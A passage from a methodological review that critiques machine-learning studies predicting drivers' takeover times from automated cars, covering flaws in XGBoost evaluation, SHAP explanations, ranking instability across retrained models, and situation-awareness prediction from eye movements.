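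Linear regression had an RMSE of 0.887 seconds, so XGBoost's was 9% lower. This modest advantage may be overstated, because Ayoub and colleagues tuned XGBoost and chose its seven predictors using the same kind of cross-validation that produced the final score. They also ran the competing models in different software and do not report how those models handled missing values. At least 120 of the original 520 rows have no time budget, and linear regression, unlike XGBoost, cannot use incomplete rows as they are. Their random forest did worse than linear regression, at 0.958 seconds, which may mean the competing models received less tuning.

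Much of the remaining error comes from a few slow groups. When Ayoub and colleagues restricted the data to average takeover times of up to six seconds, they removed only 11 of the 519 rows, but the RMSE fell from 0.806 to 0.639. A car could not apply this restriction, because takeover times are not known in advance.

### A correlation that does not fit the error

Ayoub and colleagues also report that XGBoost's predictions had a correlation of 0.883 with the actual averages, compared with 0.642 for linear regression. This suggests a much larger advantage for XGBoost than the 9% difference in error does.

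The error and the correlation are related. If the predictions have the right average and the right scale, the correlation r follows from the RMSE and the standard deviation (SD) of the data:

r = √(1 − RMSE² / SD²)

With an SD of 1.24, this gives correlations of about 0.76 for XGBoost and 0.70 for linear regression. The share of variation that XGBoost explains, r², would be about 0.58, which agrees with the adjusted R² of 0.573 that Ayoub and colleagues report but not with the correlation of 0.883.

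This is mathematically possible because a correlation ignores errors of scale. Predictions that are all twice as far from the average as they should be can still correlate perfectly with the outcome. But if XGBoost's predictions had such an error, rescaling them would cut the RMSE from 0.806 to about 0.58 seconds. XGBoost trains by reducing squared error, so training would probably have already corrected this.

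The model that uses only urgency provides a stronger check. Zhang and colleagues give average takeover times of 3.95 seconds for low urgency, 3.03 for medium and 2.25 for high. The best possible prediction from these three levels would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the 519 averages, but Ayoub and colleagues report 0.717 for this model.

One possible explanation is a small programming mistake. Statistical software often returns the correlation r between two variables as a table with four entries, which contains r twice and 1 twice because each variable correlates perfectly with itself. Averaging all four entries gives (1 + r)/2, so a true correlation of about 0.77 would appear as 0.883, and one of about 0.43 would appear as 0.717. Correlations of 0.77 and 0.43 are close to the values expected from the errors, but only the original code could confirm this explanation. The mistake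 would not affect the RMSE, so the RMSE is the safer basis for comparing the models.

### Urgency and time budget overlap

Urgency ranks first and time budget second. High urgency lowers the predicted takeover time by up to about 1 second, and low urgency raises it by up to about 1.5 seconds. The two rankings are not independent, because Zhang and colleagues derived urgency largely from the time budget. They classed urgency as high if the budget was at most 8 seconds, medium if it was between 8 and 15 seconds, and low if it was longer.

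Urgency and time budget are not identical predictors. Zhang and colleagues also counted a condition as highly urgent if the experimenter had told drivers to react as quickly as possible, and they could often judge the urgency of a condition whose time budget was unknown. The time budget distinguishes a three-second warning from a seven-second one, although both are highly urgent. This helps explain why adding the time budget lowered the error from 1.119 to 0.965 seconds.

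Still, we can learn little about drivers from the order of urgency and time budget, since the two predictors overlap and SHAP can divide the credit between them in different ways. Nor can a car maker use the order to decide which of them to work on, because in most of these experiments the way to make a takeover less urgent is to give the driver more time.

### Three explained predictions

Ayoub and colleagues explain the predictions for three conditions, starting from a base value of about 2.7 seconds:

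| Actual average (s) | Prediction (s) | Raised the prediction | Lowered the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.97 | Mean age 41 | Time budget 3.48 s, high urgency, no handheld device, no other road users |
| 3.94 | 3.91 | No visual alert, low urgency, mean age 40.9, time budget 15 s | No handheld device, high-fidelity simulator |
| 8.70 | 7.88 | Visual alert, medium-fidelity simulator, mean age 38.5, low urgency, time budget 30 s | No handheld device |

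Urgency and time budget also overlap here. The explanation for the fastest group lists a short budget and high urgency as separate reasons, although a budget of 3.48 seconds is enough to make the condition highly urgent. In the second and third rows, the absence of a visual alert raises one prediction and its presence raises the other. This can happen because a SHAP value depends on the other predictors, so neither explanation is a good basis for advice to add or remove a visual alert.

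The predictions are very close, but Ayoub and colleagues do not state whether they held these three conditions out of training, and there are reasons to doubt it. The first two predictions are within 0.1 seconds of the actual averages, while the model's mean absolute error in cross-validation was about 0.5 seconds. The third condition has the longest average in the data, and only three others are above seven seconds. A model trained without it would have had very little basis for predicting 7.88 seconds, unless the training data included a similar condition from the same study.

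Ayoub and colleagues describe the three conditions as randomly selected, although a random draw of three would include the one with the longest average takeover time only about once in 173 attempts. The explanations describe the model's calculations whether or not it was trained on these conditions, but the close match between predicted and actual takeover times is evidence of accuracy only if it was not.

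### Reading the coloured plots

Ayoub and colleagues looked for interactions by colouring each dependence plot by a second predictor. In the plot for urgency, the colour shows whether the takeover request included a visual alert. Among highly urgent conditions, those without a visual alert have higher SHAP values. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that omitting the visual alert slows takeovers when urgency is high. They find this counter-intuitive because visual alerts are otherwise associated with slower takeovers.

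But the vertical axis of this plot shows the SHAP value of urgency rather than the predicted takeover time, and the two can move in opposite directions. The earlier example with urgency and a handheld device shows how:

| | Predicted takeover time (s) | SHAP value of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, no device | 2.0 | −0.575 |
| Urgent, device | 2.4 | −0.725 |

The model predicts that holding a device makes drivers 0.4 seconds slower in urgent situations. But in a dependence plot for urgency, the dots for drivers with a device would appear below those for drivers without one, because urgency shortens the takeover by 1.6 seconds for drivers with a device (from 4.0 to 2.4) and by only 1.0 second for the others (from 3.0 to 2.0). Someone who read the plot as Ayoub and colleagues read theirs would conclude that holding a device makes drivers faster in urgent situations.

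The pattern for visual alerts could have the same cause. It would appear if visual alerts slowed drivers at every level of urgency, but by less when urgency was high. The plot alone is not enough to distinguish this from a real reversal. That would require comparing the model's predictions for highly urgent conditions with and without a visual alert.

At least two of the other surprising results could come from the same misreading. Ayoub and colleagues report that high urgency makes takeovers slower in high-fidelity simulators, a result they call unreasonable. They base this on the SHAP values of simulator fidelity, which leave out most of urgency's effect. They also report that a longer time budget makes takeovers slightly faster when the driver's hands are free. This pattern would appear if a handheld device delayed drivers more when the budget is long. The SHAP value for free hands would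 then be further below zero at long budgets, even if predicted takeover time still rose with the budget.

### What the colours can miss

The plots also appear to be ordinary dependence plots, although Ayoub and colleagues give the formula for SHAP interaction values. Their vertical axes show the SHAP values of single predictors, and the software automatically chose the second predictor, which is shown by colour. The documentation for SHAP's scatter plot says that a coloured pattern of this kind "suggests" an interaction. The software chooses the second predictor using a shortcut that groups the SHAP values into bins, and an older page of the SHAP documentation says that finding the strongest interaction requires computing the interaction values themselves.

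A coloured dependence plot can mislead when predictors are related, because its vertical spread combines a predictor's interactions with all the others. For example, if visual alerts are more common in high-fidelity simulators, colouring the dots by alert could show a pattern that is due to the simulator. SHAP interaction values would be a better check because they separate the model's interactions by pair of predictors.

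Even correctly computed interaction values may describe interactions that exist only in the model. In *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten unrelated predictors, with no interactions. XGBoost still learned some weak ones from the simulated data. One of them produced a clear pattern in the interaction values, which reappeared when the same model was applied to new data. The pattern seemed to go away only when the model was retrained on random resamples of the training data. The simulation had 10,000 cases, while Ayoub and colleagues had 519. They trained many models during cross-validation but do not report whether the patterns in their plots appeared in all of them.

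### Visual alerts and the simulator

Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the odd result about visual alerts may instead reflect differences in simulator fidelity. Among highly urgent conditions, 44.1% of those with a visual alert used a high-fidelity simulator, compared with 19.2% of those without a visual alert. Takeovers were faster in high-fidelity simulators, which could make the alerts appear beneficial.

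Simulator fidelity is reasonable to check, but its effect is probably too small. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, average takeover times from high-fidelity simulators are only about 0.2 seconds shorter than the rest, so a difference of 25 percentage points in the share of such simulators would shift the average by about 0.05 seconds. The model also includes simulator fidelity as a predictor, so SHAP should already assign much of this difference to the simulator.

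The main effect of visual alerts is hard to interpret too. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that visual alerts slow takeovers because they are less noticeable than sounds or vibrations. But the predictor only records whether the alert had a visual part. Only 84 conditions in the dataset had no sound, so at least 276 of the 360 conditions with a visual alert also had one, and the comparison is mostly not between seeing an alert and hearing one. Some conditions without a visual alert also had no takeover request.

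Experiments address noticeability more directly. In the few studies that compared alert types, Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers were 1.41 seconds faster on average with a sound than with a purely visual alert, and faster by the same amount with a vibration. This supports Ayoub and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that adding a visual message to a sound slows drivers down. In Zhang and colleagues' regression, whether the alert had a visual part made no significant difference to takeover time.

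### The age of a group

In the SHAP plot for age, the predicted takeover time rises until a mean age of 45 and then falls. Ayoub and colleagues warn that most participants were younger than 45, so the fall is based on little data. At younger ages, they find that the contribution of age varies with the time budget, and they suggest that drivers between 30 and 45 are more careful than those under 30.

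The data contain only the mean ages of groups, and the relationship between age and takeover time can differ between group averages and individual drivers. Suppose one study uses an urgent scenario and finds average takeover times of 2.1 seconds for 22-year-olds and 2.0 for 28-year-olds. Another uses a relaxed scenario and finds 3.4 seconds for 38-year-olds and 3.3 for 44-year-olds. The older group is faster in each study, but takeover time mostly rises with age across all four averages.

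This is a well-known problem in medical research. Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, uses age as an example in its handbook and warns that a relationship across studies can even have the opposite direction to the one within each study. In *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) examined 81 medical meta-analyses that related treatment effects to characteristics of the studies. They classed 53 as susceptible to this problem because the analysis used an average patient characteristic, such as mean age.

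XGBoost can adjust for recorded differences between studies, such as time budget in the invented example, but not for unrecorded ones, such as the exact instructions or the intensity of the alert. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.38 between a group's mean age and the fidelity of the simulator. They cite an earlier review's explanation that universities tend to test students in simple simulators, while companies with expensive simulators recruit middle-aged drivers.

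The six studies that directly compared younger and older groups are better evidence about age. Most compared groups far apart in age, such as 20 and 70 years, yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on takeover time. They suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but also drive more cautiously, and so take over promptly even when there is no need to hurry. The rise and fall in the SHAP plot may therefore accurately describe the model but not drivers as they age.

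### Test conditions from familiar studies

Adding mean age as a predictor lowered the RMSE from 0.965 to 0.851 seconds, a larger drop than the next four predictors produced together. This is surprising if age has no clear effect within studies. One likely reason is that mean age helps the model distinguish individual studies.

In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so those conditions usually share a mean age. A mean age like 40.9 years may occur in only one or two studies. If the drivers in a four-condition study with that mean age were unusually slow for some unrecorded reason, the model can learn from three of the conditions that groups with a mean age of 40.9 are slow, and then predict a slow takeover for the fourth.

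Cross-validation does not prevent this if it assigns rows to folds at random, as Ayoub and colleagues appear to have done. If a study has four conditions and one is in the test fold, the chance that the other three are in it too is only about one in a thousand. Almost every test condition from such a study therefore has at least one similar condition from the same study in the training data. Repeating this with 100 random splits makes the score more stable but doesn't remove the overlap. The same problem arises when one driver's takeovers are in both the training and the test data.

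Zhang and colleagues divided the variation their regression could not explain into differences between studies and differences between conditions within a study. On their logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.136 between studies and 0.038 within them, so almost four fifths of the unexplained variation was between studies. A model could therefore predict takeover times much more accurately if its inputs identified the study.

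The RMSE of 0.806 seconds therefore probably measures how well the model predicts a new condition in a study from its training data. Its error for a new study or a new car is likely to be higher. The problem may also have exaggerated XGBoost's advantage over linear regression, because a tree can separate groups with a mean age of 40.9 from those with a mean age of 40, while a regression with a single slope for age cannot.

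Zhang, De Winter and colleagues (2019) published the data in *Supplementary data for the article Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, so the explanation would be easy to test by repeating the analysis with all conditions from each study in the same fold. If age then contributed much less, that would support it.

### Two lists of seven predictors

Zhang and colleagues also arrived at a model with seven variables. They used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression in which each study can be faster or slower overall for unrecorded reasons, and kept the variables that were statistically significant. Only three of the seven are the same:

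| Variable | Ayoub and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Estimated change from a 2.15 s baseline in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | yes | yes | +1.28 s for low instead of high urgency |
| Handheld device | yes | yes | +0.56 s |
| Other road users | yes | yes | +0.43 s |
| Time budget | yes | no | |
| Mean age | yes | no | |
| Visual alert | yes | no | |
| Simulator fidelity | yes | no | |
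| Level of automation | no | yes | −0.53 s for Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above |
| Sound in the alert | no | yes | +0.51 s without sound |
| Vibration in the alert | no | yes | −0.35 s |
| Visual task | no | yes | −0.20 s without the task |

Ayoub and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection methods, since they chose predictors by their contribution to the predictions, while Zhang and colleagues chose them by significance. This explains part of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left out redundant variables, which would explain why they kept urgency and dropped the time budget.

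How each model accounts for differences between studies probably matters too. Mean age and simulator fidelity vary mostly between studies. The mixed model has a study term that can account for unusually fast or slow takeovers in a particular study, so these variables add less to its predictions. XGBoost had no variable for the study and could only approximate it from characteristics like these. They can therefore improve XGBoost's predictions even if changing them would not affect takeover time.

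Being on both lists is only weak confirmation, because both analyses used the same data. Comparisons between studies are also observational, even when each study is a randomised experiment, because nobody assigns drivers to studies at random. Cochrane illustrates this with bone marrow transplants from siblings. Success may appear to depend on the donor's age, but it probably depends on the patient's age, which tends to be close to the donor's.

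Comparisons within studies give the better evidence on the three shared variables. Longer time budgets and handheld devices each added more than a second to the average takeover time when experimenters varied them. Surrounding traffic added 0.49 seconds, but that figure comes from five studies at most. The SHAP plots match these experiments on the direction of all three effects.

Drivers' second takeover was on average 1.00 second faster than their first, one of the largest effects in the experiments. It is on neither list because prior experience was not among the 18 variables. Neither XGBoost nor the mixed model could use prior experience, so no SHAP ranking of these data could have revealed its effect.

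## How far a SHAP ranking describes the model

SHAP values describe one trained model. If a second model, trained in the same way on the same takeovers, predicts just as well but ranks the predictors differently, the first ranking was partly due to chance in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) measured how often this happens.

They trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, which determines the random sample of rows and predictors each tree can use. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 (positive or negative), at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the others about which predictor ranked higher. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

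Caraker and colleagues introduce this result as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey counts a swap anywhere in the ranking, even between two predictors near the bottom. Datasets with more predictors have more pairs that could swap. Of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 predictors, 12 were unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. Kim and Jo's takeover model, with 21 predictors, would fall barely within the larger group.

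Explanations of single predictions can also differ between models. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the top reason for each rejection across them. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on the model. Takeover models that use several correlated measures of eye movement could likewise produce different explanations for one driver's slow response.

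### Why the first choice matters

Suppose a model predicts takeover time from the share of time a driver looks away from the road and the number of glances away. The two features have a correlation of 0.9 and predict takeover time equally well.

When the program builds the first tree, splitting on A or on B reduces the error by almost the same amount, so the choice can depend on the random sample of rows. If it picks A, the tree captures much of what A can predict, including most of what B could have predicted. Later trees fit the remaining errors, where B helps only by adding information that A lacks. The trees therefore use A more often, and SHAP assigns A most of the credit. With another seed, B might come first and get most of the credit, while the predictions hardly change.

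The same three researchers call this first-mover bias and test it in a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). They simulated 50 predictors in ten correlated groups of five. The top predictor's share of its group's credit grew as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the results.

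Their other main evidence is weaker. A very large boosted model, with about 15,000 trees, gave the least reproducible rankings at every level of correlation. When predictors within a group had a correlation of 0.95, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.927 for this model and 0.952 for a normally tuned one. But the large model was also less reproducible when predictors were uncorrelated, at 0.955 compared with 0.972. No predictor can displace a correlated one in that case, so most of the large model's disadvantage must have another cause.

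Random forests partly avoid the problem because each tree chooses between A and B independently. Caraker and colleagues compared runs on a breast cancer dataset with 30 closely related measurements. The rank correlation between runs was 0.92 for a random forest and 0.38 for an XGBoost model that they retuned for each run. This matters for takeover research because Du and colleagues got their best results from random forests, as did Kim and Jo.

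### How uneven the credit gets

*The Attribution Impossibility* also contains a formula for the imbalance. If A and B have correlation ρ, A accounts for a share ρ² of the variance of B and leaves 1 − ρ². Caraker and colleagues assume that the trees split on A and B in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ², and that credit is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of A's credit to B's is then

1 / (1 − ρ²)

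For ρ = 0.9 this is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. Out of 100 splits, 84 would use A and 16 would use B.

The formula also assumes that the trees capture all of A's signal before B gets a chance. A single split can't do this, because it only separates high values from low ones. If A has a normal distribution, a split at the median captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. Putting this into the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.81), or about 2.1. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, the measured ratios of splits were:

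| Successive splits per tree | Ratio of splits on the first-chosen predictor to splits on the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.49 |

The corrected formula fits trees with one split well but does not explain the other rows. With ten successive splits, the ratio was already 2.23 at a correlation of only 0.3. Credit is also not strictly proportional to the number of splits. In the breast cancer data, credit per split varied between models by about 35% for the simplest trees and by 66% for trees with six levels. The 5.3 is therefore an upper-end figure from an idealised model and is not suitable for correcting the SHAP values of a real one.

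### Why no single ranking fits every model

The theorem in the paper's title does not depend on this formula. It concerns three properties that a ranking could have:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts A above B whenever the model gives A more credit.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one predictor above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose two equally good models exist, one that gives feature A more credit and one that gives feature B more. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is stable, it is the same for both models, so it is not faithful to the one that gives B more credit. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once.

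Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof language Lean, and it is correct. It is also close to a truism, since one ranking can't match two different rankings. The theorem assumes the more important point, that two models with different rankings exist. Correlation between features makes this assumption likely to hold. If swapping features A and B would change nothing about the data, each is equally likely to rank above the other.

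### Predictors that overlap without being twins

Few pairs of takeover predictors are exact twins. Urgency and time budget in the pooled takeover data, for example, overlap without being identical. For such pairs, the chance of a reversal depends on two numbers: Δ, the average difference in credit between the predictors, and σ, the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

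Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say A has an average credit of 0.30 seconds and B has 0.24, so that Δ is 0.06. If σ is 0.05, about 12% of models will rank B first. If σ is 0.12, about 31% will.

Caraker and colleagues tested this formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when Δ was at least half of σ. For closer pairs, it predicted reversals in 40% of cases, but they occurred in only 18%.

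Two highly correlated features can keep a stable order if their credit differs enough. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar credit, and retraining reversed their order 48% of the time. Average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ more in credit, and their order changed only 2% of the time. In data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age had about three times as much credit.

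It is less clear how much the effects of two correlated predictors must differ for retrained models to rank them in the same order. When Caraker and colleagues simulated pairs of predictors with a correlation of 0.7, two retrained models disagreed about the order half of the time if the true effects were equal, and never if the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, their results conflict. In one set of simulations, 40% of comparisons still disagreed when the effects differed by 0.5, while in another, none disagreed when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9. A takeover researcher therefore can't rely on a general threshold and has to retrain the model to check whether the order holds.

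Even a stable ranking can understate how well feature B predicts. B may get little credit because the trees usually split on feature A first, although B alone would predict almost as well as A.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging each predictor's SHAP values across them, and reporting a tie when the difference between two predictors is unclear. Suppose A and B are identical yes-or-no measures of distraction, half of the drivers are distracted, and distraction adds one second. A model that uses only A gives A a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 and B a value of zero, while a model that uses only B reverses these values. Averaged over many models, both values are close to 0.25.

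Two features will rarely receive exactly equal credit, so the procedure needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in credit by its standard error (σ divided by the square root of the number of models) and report a tie if the ratio is below 1.96.

The number 25 is only a rule of thumb. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models. Twenty-five is enough if Δ is at least a third of σ. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, Δ is only 0.15σ, so about 120 models are needed. Averages over 25 models still reversed that pair 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages over 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was presumably only one such average and no other to compare it with.

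They also treat a pair that passes the test as stable, but only its average order across models is stable. With 25 models, a pair can reach the test's threshold of 1.96 when Δ is 0.39σ, and about 35% of the individual models would still rank it in the opposite order. A researcher who publishes one model's ranking needs to know what share of models reverse the order, as well as the test result.

The companion paper describes a more elaborate version of the method, which trains 200 models with varied settings and selects up to 30 that use different predictors. Training one model with 30 different seeds worked just as well in the linear simulation. On the breast cancer data, the elaborate version gave more consistent rankings between runs, with a rank correlation of 0.93 instead of 0.86. Most takeover researchers could start by varying only the seed.

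An average over models describes the training procedure and may not describe any particular model. In the example with identical predictors, no model gives A and B 0.25 each. If a car maker installs one of these models, that model's own SHAP values are the right ones to explain its behavior.

Averaging also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the sample of drivers. Caraker and colleagues varied the simulated dataset and the training seed separately. For a single tuned model, the dataset accounted for 38% of the variation in credit and the seed for 41%. After averaging, the dataset accounted for 74% of the remaining variation. They used 5,000 simulated cases, so the choice of drivers would probably matter much more in Kim and Jo's study, which had 26 drivers.

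A reproducible ranking can still be wrong about what affects the outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a similar method, and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. In the paper's tests, averaging explanations over several accurate models brought them closer to the true effects but did not remove the mismatch.

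### Reading the values of one fixed model

Retraining is irrelevant to someone who only wants to understand one finished model. But even then, it is hard to infer from a SHAP value what the model would predict if a predictor changed. Here are three models that predict takeover time in seconds from the time budget alone, with four equally common budgets:

| Model | 5 s | 7 s | 9 s | 15 s | SHAP value at 7 s |
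|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

With only one predictor, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Models 1 and 2 both have a SHAP value of zero at a budget of seven seconds, although around that point model 1 predicts slower takeovers for longer budgets and model 2 predicts faster ones. Models 1 and 3 make the same predictions between five and nine seconds but have different SHAP values, because their predictions differ for drivers who get 15 seconds.

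Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to every method that, like SHAP, has two properties. The first is local accuracy. The second is that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor, the method explains each predictor using only that predictor's function. If the possible models are flexible enough, any SHAP value can occur with any model behaviour near the case in question. The SHAP value alone therefore can't show whether the model's prediction rises or falls as the predictor increases near that case.

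Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which a test correctly identifies each of the two possibilities. For any test that uses only the SHAP value, the two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP has them both. The theorem limits what a user can infer from such a method.)

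The theorem's coin-toss result is a worst case over all possible models, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads half of the time in practice. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the SHAP value differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used SHAP values to guess whether raising a predictor would raise the output. The accuracy of these guesses was close to chance in almost all tests.

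They did not test tree ensembles, and their theorem does not strictly cover them, because it requires models whose output can follow a sloping line, and a tree's output can change only in steps. But a tree with three splits could reproduce any row of the table above, so the ambiguity exists for trees too. Testing would be needed to find out how often it causes errors in real takeover models.

### Credit for a predictor that makes no difference

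A related criticism comes from logic. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva, who showed that SHAP can rank predictors wrongly in models with yes-or-no inputs. They call a predictor irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction, and such predictors can still have non-zero SHAP values. An invented takeover model shows how this happens:

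| | No phone | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Drowsy | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model predicts that having a phone delays takeover by two seconds for alert drivers. For drowsy drivers, it predicts a takeover time of 3.0 seconds with or without the phone, perhaps because they have stopped using it. If all four combinations of alertness and phone are equally common, the base value, which is the model's average prediction, is 2.75 seconds.

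For a drowsy driver with a phone, revealing drowsiness first raises the expected time from 2.75 to 3.0, and revealing the phone then adds nothing. Revealing the phone first raises it to 3.25, and drowsiness then lowers it to 3.0. SHAP averages the two orders, giving the phone +0.25 and drowsiness 0, even though the model predicts 3.0 for any drowsy driver, with or without a phone.

SHAP values are averages and should be read only as averages. The +0.25 reflects that learning a driver has a phone raises the expected time if we don't yet know whether the driver is drowsy. Reading the values this way rules out some common interpretations. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took a SHAP value near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. In the example, drowsiness has a SHAP value of exactly zero, although an alert driver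 with a phone would get a prediction half a second longer.

Another reply is that the critics chose the wrong comparison, since SHAP values depend on the background drivers. For the drowsy driver with a phone, the options are:

| Drivers used for comparison | SHAP value of phone | SHAP value of drowsiness |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | +0.25 | 0 |
| Alert, no phone | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Drowsy, no phone | 0 | 0 |

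The last row correctly shows that the phone makes no difference to the model's prediction for this driver. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. This is too relativistic if the researcher has a definite question. For example, someone who wants to know what the model would predict for this driver without a phone should use the last row.

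But the last row is just the difference between two predictions, which anyone can get without SHAP by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. It works especially well for tree ensembles because their predictions change only at split points, so a limited number of runs covers every possible value of one predictor.

### Changing how a predictor is coded

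Before training, researchers decide whether to enter a predictor such as age or time budget as a number or as categories. Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary choices like grouping ages into bins can change a predictor's SHAP importance.

This can happen even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model predicts 2 seconds for short time budgets, 3 for medium ones and 4 for long ones, all equally common. It adds one second if the driver has a phone, which half of them do. If the time budget is stored in a single column, its SHAP values are −1, 0 and +1, with a mean absolute value of 0.67. The phone's SHAP values are ±0.5, with a mean absolute value of 0.5, so the time budget ranks first.

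Now the researcher replaces the budget column with two yes-or-no columns, "short" and "long". The SHAP value for "short" is −0.67 for drivers with a short budget and +0.33 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.44. The mean for "long" is also 0.44. The phone now ranks first, although the model's prediction for each driver has not changed.

Adding up the two columns' SHAP values for each driver before taking absolute values restores the 0.67. Changing the bin boundaries is harder to undo. If medium and long budgets share a bin, the model has to give them the same prediction, so the explanation can't distinguish them either.

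### Checks for a takeover study

Testing for most of these problems takes little computing time, because takeover datasets are small. Caraker and colleagues trained and explained 50 models on the 569 breast cancer cases in under ten minutes on a single processor core.

A researcher can train 25 models with different seeds and count how often each pair of predictors switches order in the SHAP ranking. The models need row or column sampling, because Caraker and colleagues found that without it XGBoost trains the same model whatever the seed. XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default, so the short program in their paper, which changes only the seed, would train 25 identical models and make any ranking look perfectly stable. The researcher should also use the same test cases for every model. In the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when the test cases changed with the seed,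 and 102 when they did not.

This is worth repeating with resampled drivers, because the order of two predictors may stay the same under every seed and still depend on three unusual people. Drawing whole drivers with replacement keeps each person's takeovers together.

For two overlapping predictors, the researcher can also leave out each one in turn and retrain. If the held-out error barely rises and the remaining predictor gains the attribution of the one removed, the model can use either of them, and their order is weak evidence of which is more informative. The article could then report them as a group, for example "glance measures together contribute 0.4 seconds, and their order changes in 30% of models". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping by proving that, when a group of predictors is correlated, attributions to single predictors can fail even for simple functions, while attributions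 to whole groups can succeed.

If the study uses bins, retraining the model with different bin boundaries will show whether the ranking depends on them. To support a claim such as "the model predicts a faster takeover without the phone", researchers should change the relevant input for each driver, run the model again and report how its predictions change. They should leave out drivers for whom the new combination of values would be unrealistic.

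## Situation awareness predicted from eye movements

A driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing what is in the next lane. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives, understands and anticipates the surrounding traffic. A car that could estimate it might help drivers who are not yet ready. Zhou and colleagues trained LightGBM to predict situation awareness from eye movements and other measurements, and used SHAP to find out which measurements affected the model's predictions.

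### Rebuilding a scene from memory

Their data come from a Delft experiment reported in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020). Students watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat of an automated car. The clips lasted 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, and in 16 of them the car ahead braked to a standstill. After each clip, the students chose a manoeuvre and rated the danger. They then placed cars on a top-down view to rebuild the last moment of the clip, and rated how difficult this was.

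Zhou and colleagues scored awareness from errors in the number, positions and relative speeds of the cars in the rebuilt scene. They rescaled each error to a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect) and averaged the three scores.

Zhou and colleagues report 33 participants and 32 videos in their abstract, but 32 participants and 33 videos in the body of the article. The body is right, since Lu and colleagues give the same numbers. Both versions give 1,056 viewings. Five of the 33 videos were practice clips, after which the viewers saw the correct answer. Lu and colleagues discarded one person's eye recordings because of a calibration problem, but the 1,056 viewings include that person's 33.

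The score covers every car in the scene, even those that don't affect the choice of manoeuvre. Lu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between awareness and good decisions. In some clips a car blocked the left lane, so the viewer had to steer right. Of the viewers who did so, 31% then rebuilt the scene without a car close by on the left. A model that predicts the awareness score accurately could therefore still predict poorly how well someone will take over.

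### A full model and an eye-only model

Zhou and colleagues started with 28 predictors, 16 of them from the eye tracker. Like Ayoub and colleagues, they added predictors in order of SHAP value and kept the number of predictors that gave the lowest cross-validation error. They did this once with all the predictors and once with only the eye measures. Several of the eye measures describe fixations, short periods when the eye rests on one spot.

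| | Full model | Eye-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors kept | 14 | 9 |
| Error (RMSE) | 0.108 | 0.121 |
| Top five predictors | Clip length, correct decision, decision time, rated difficulty, rear-mirror fixations | Rear-mirror fixations, average pupil size, longest fixation, variation in fixation length, variation in pupil size |

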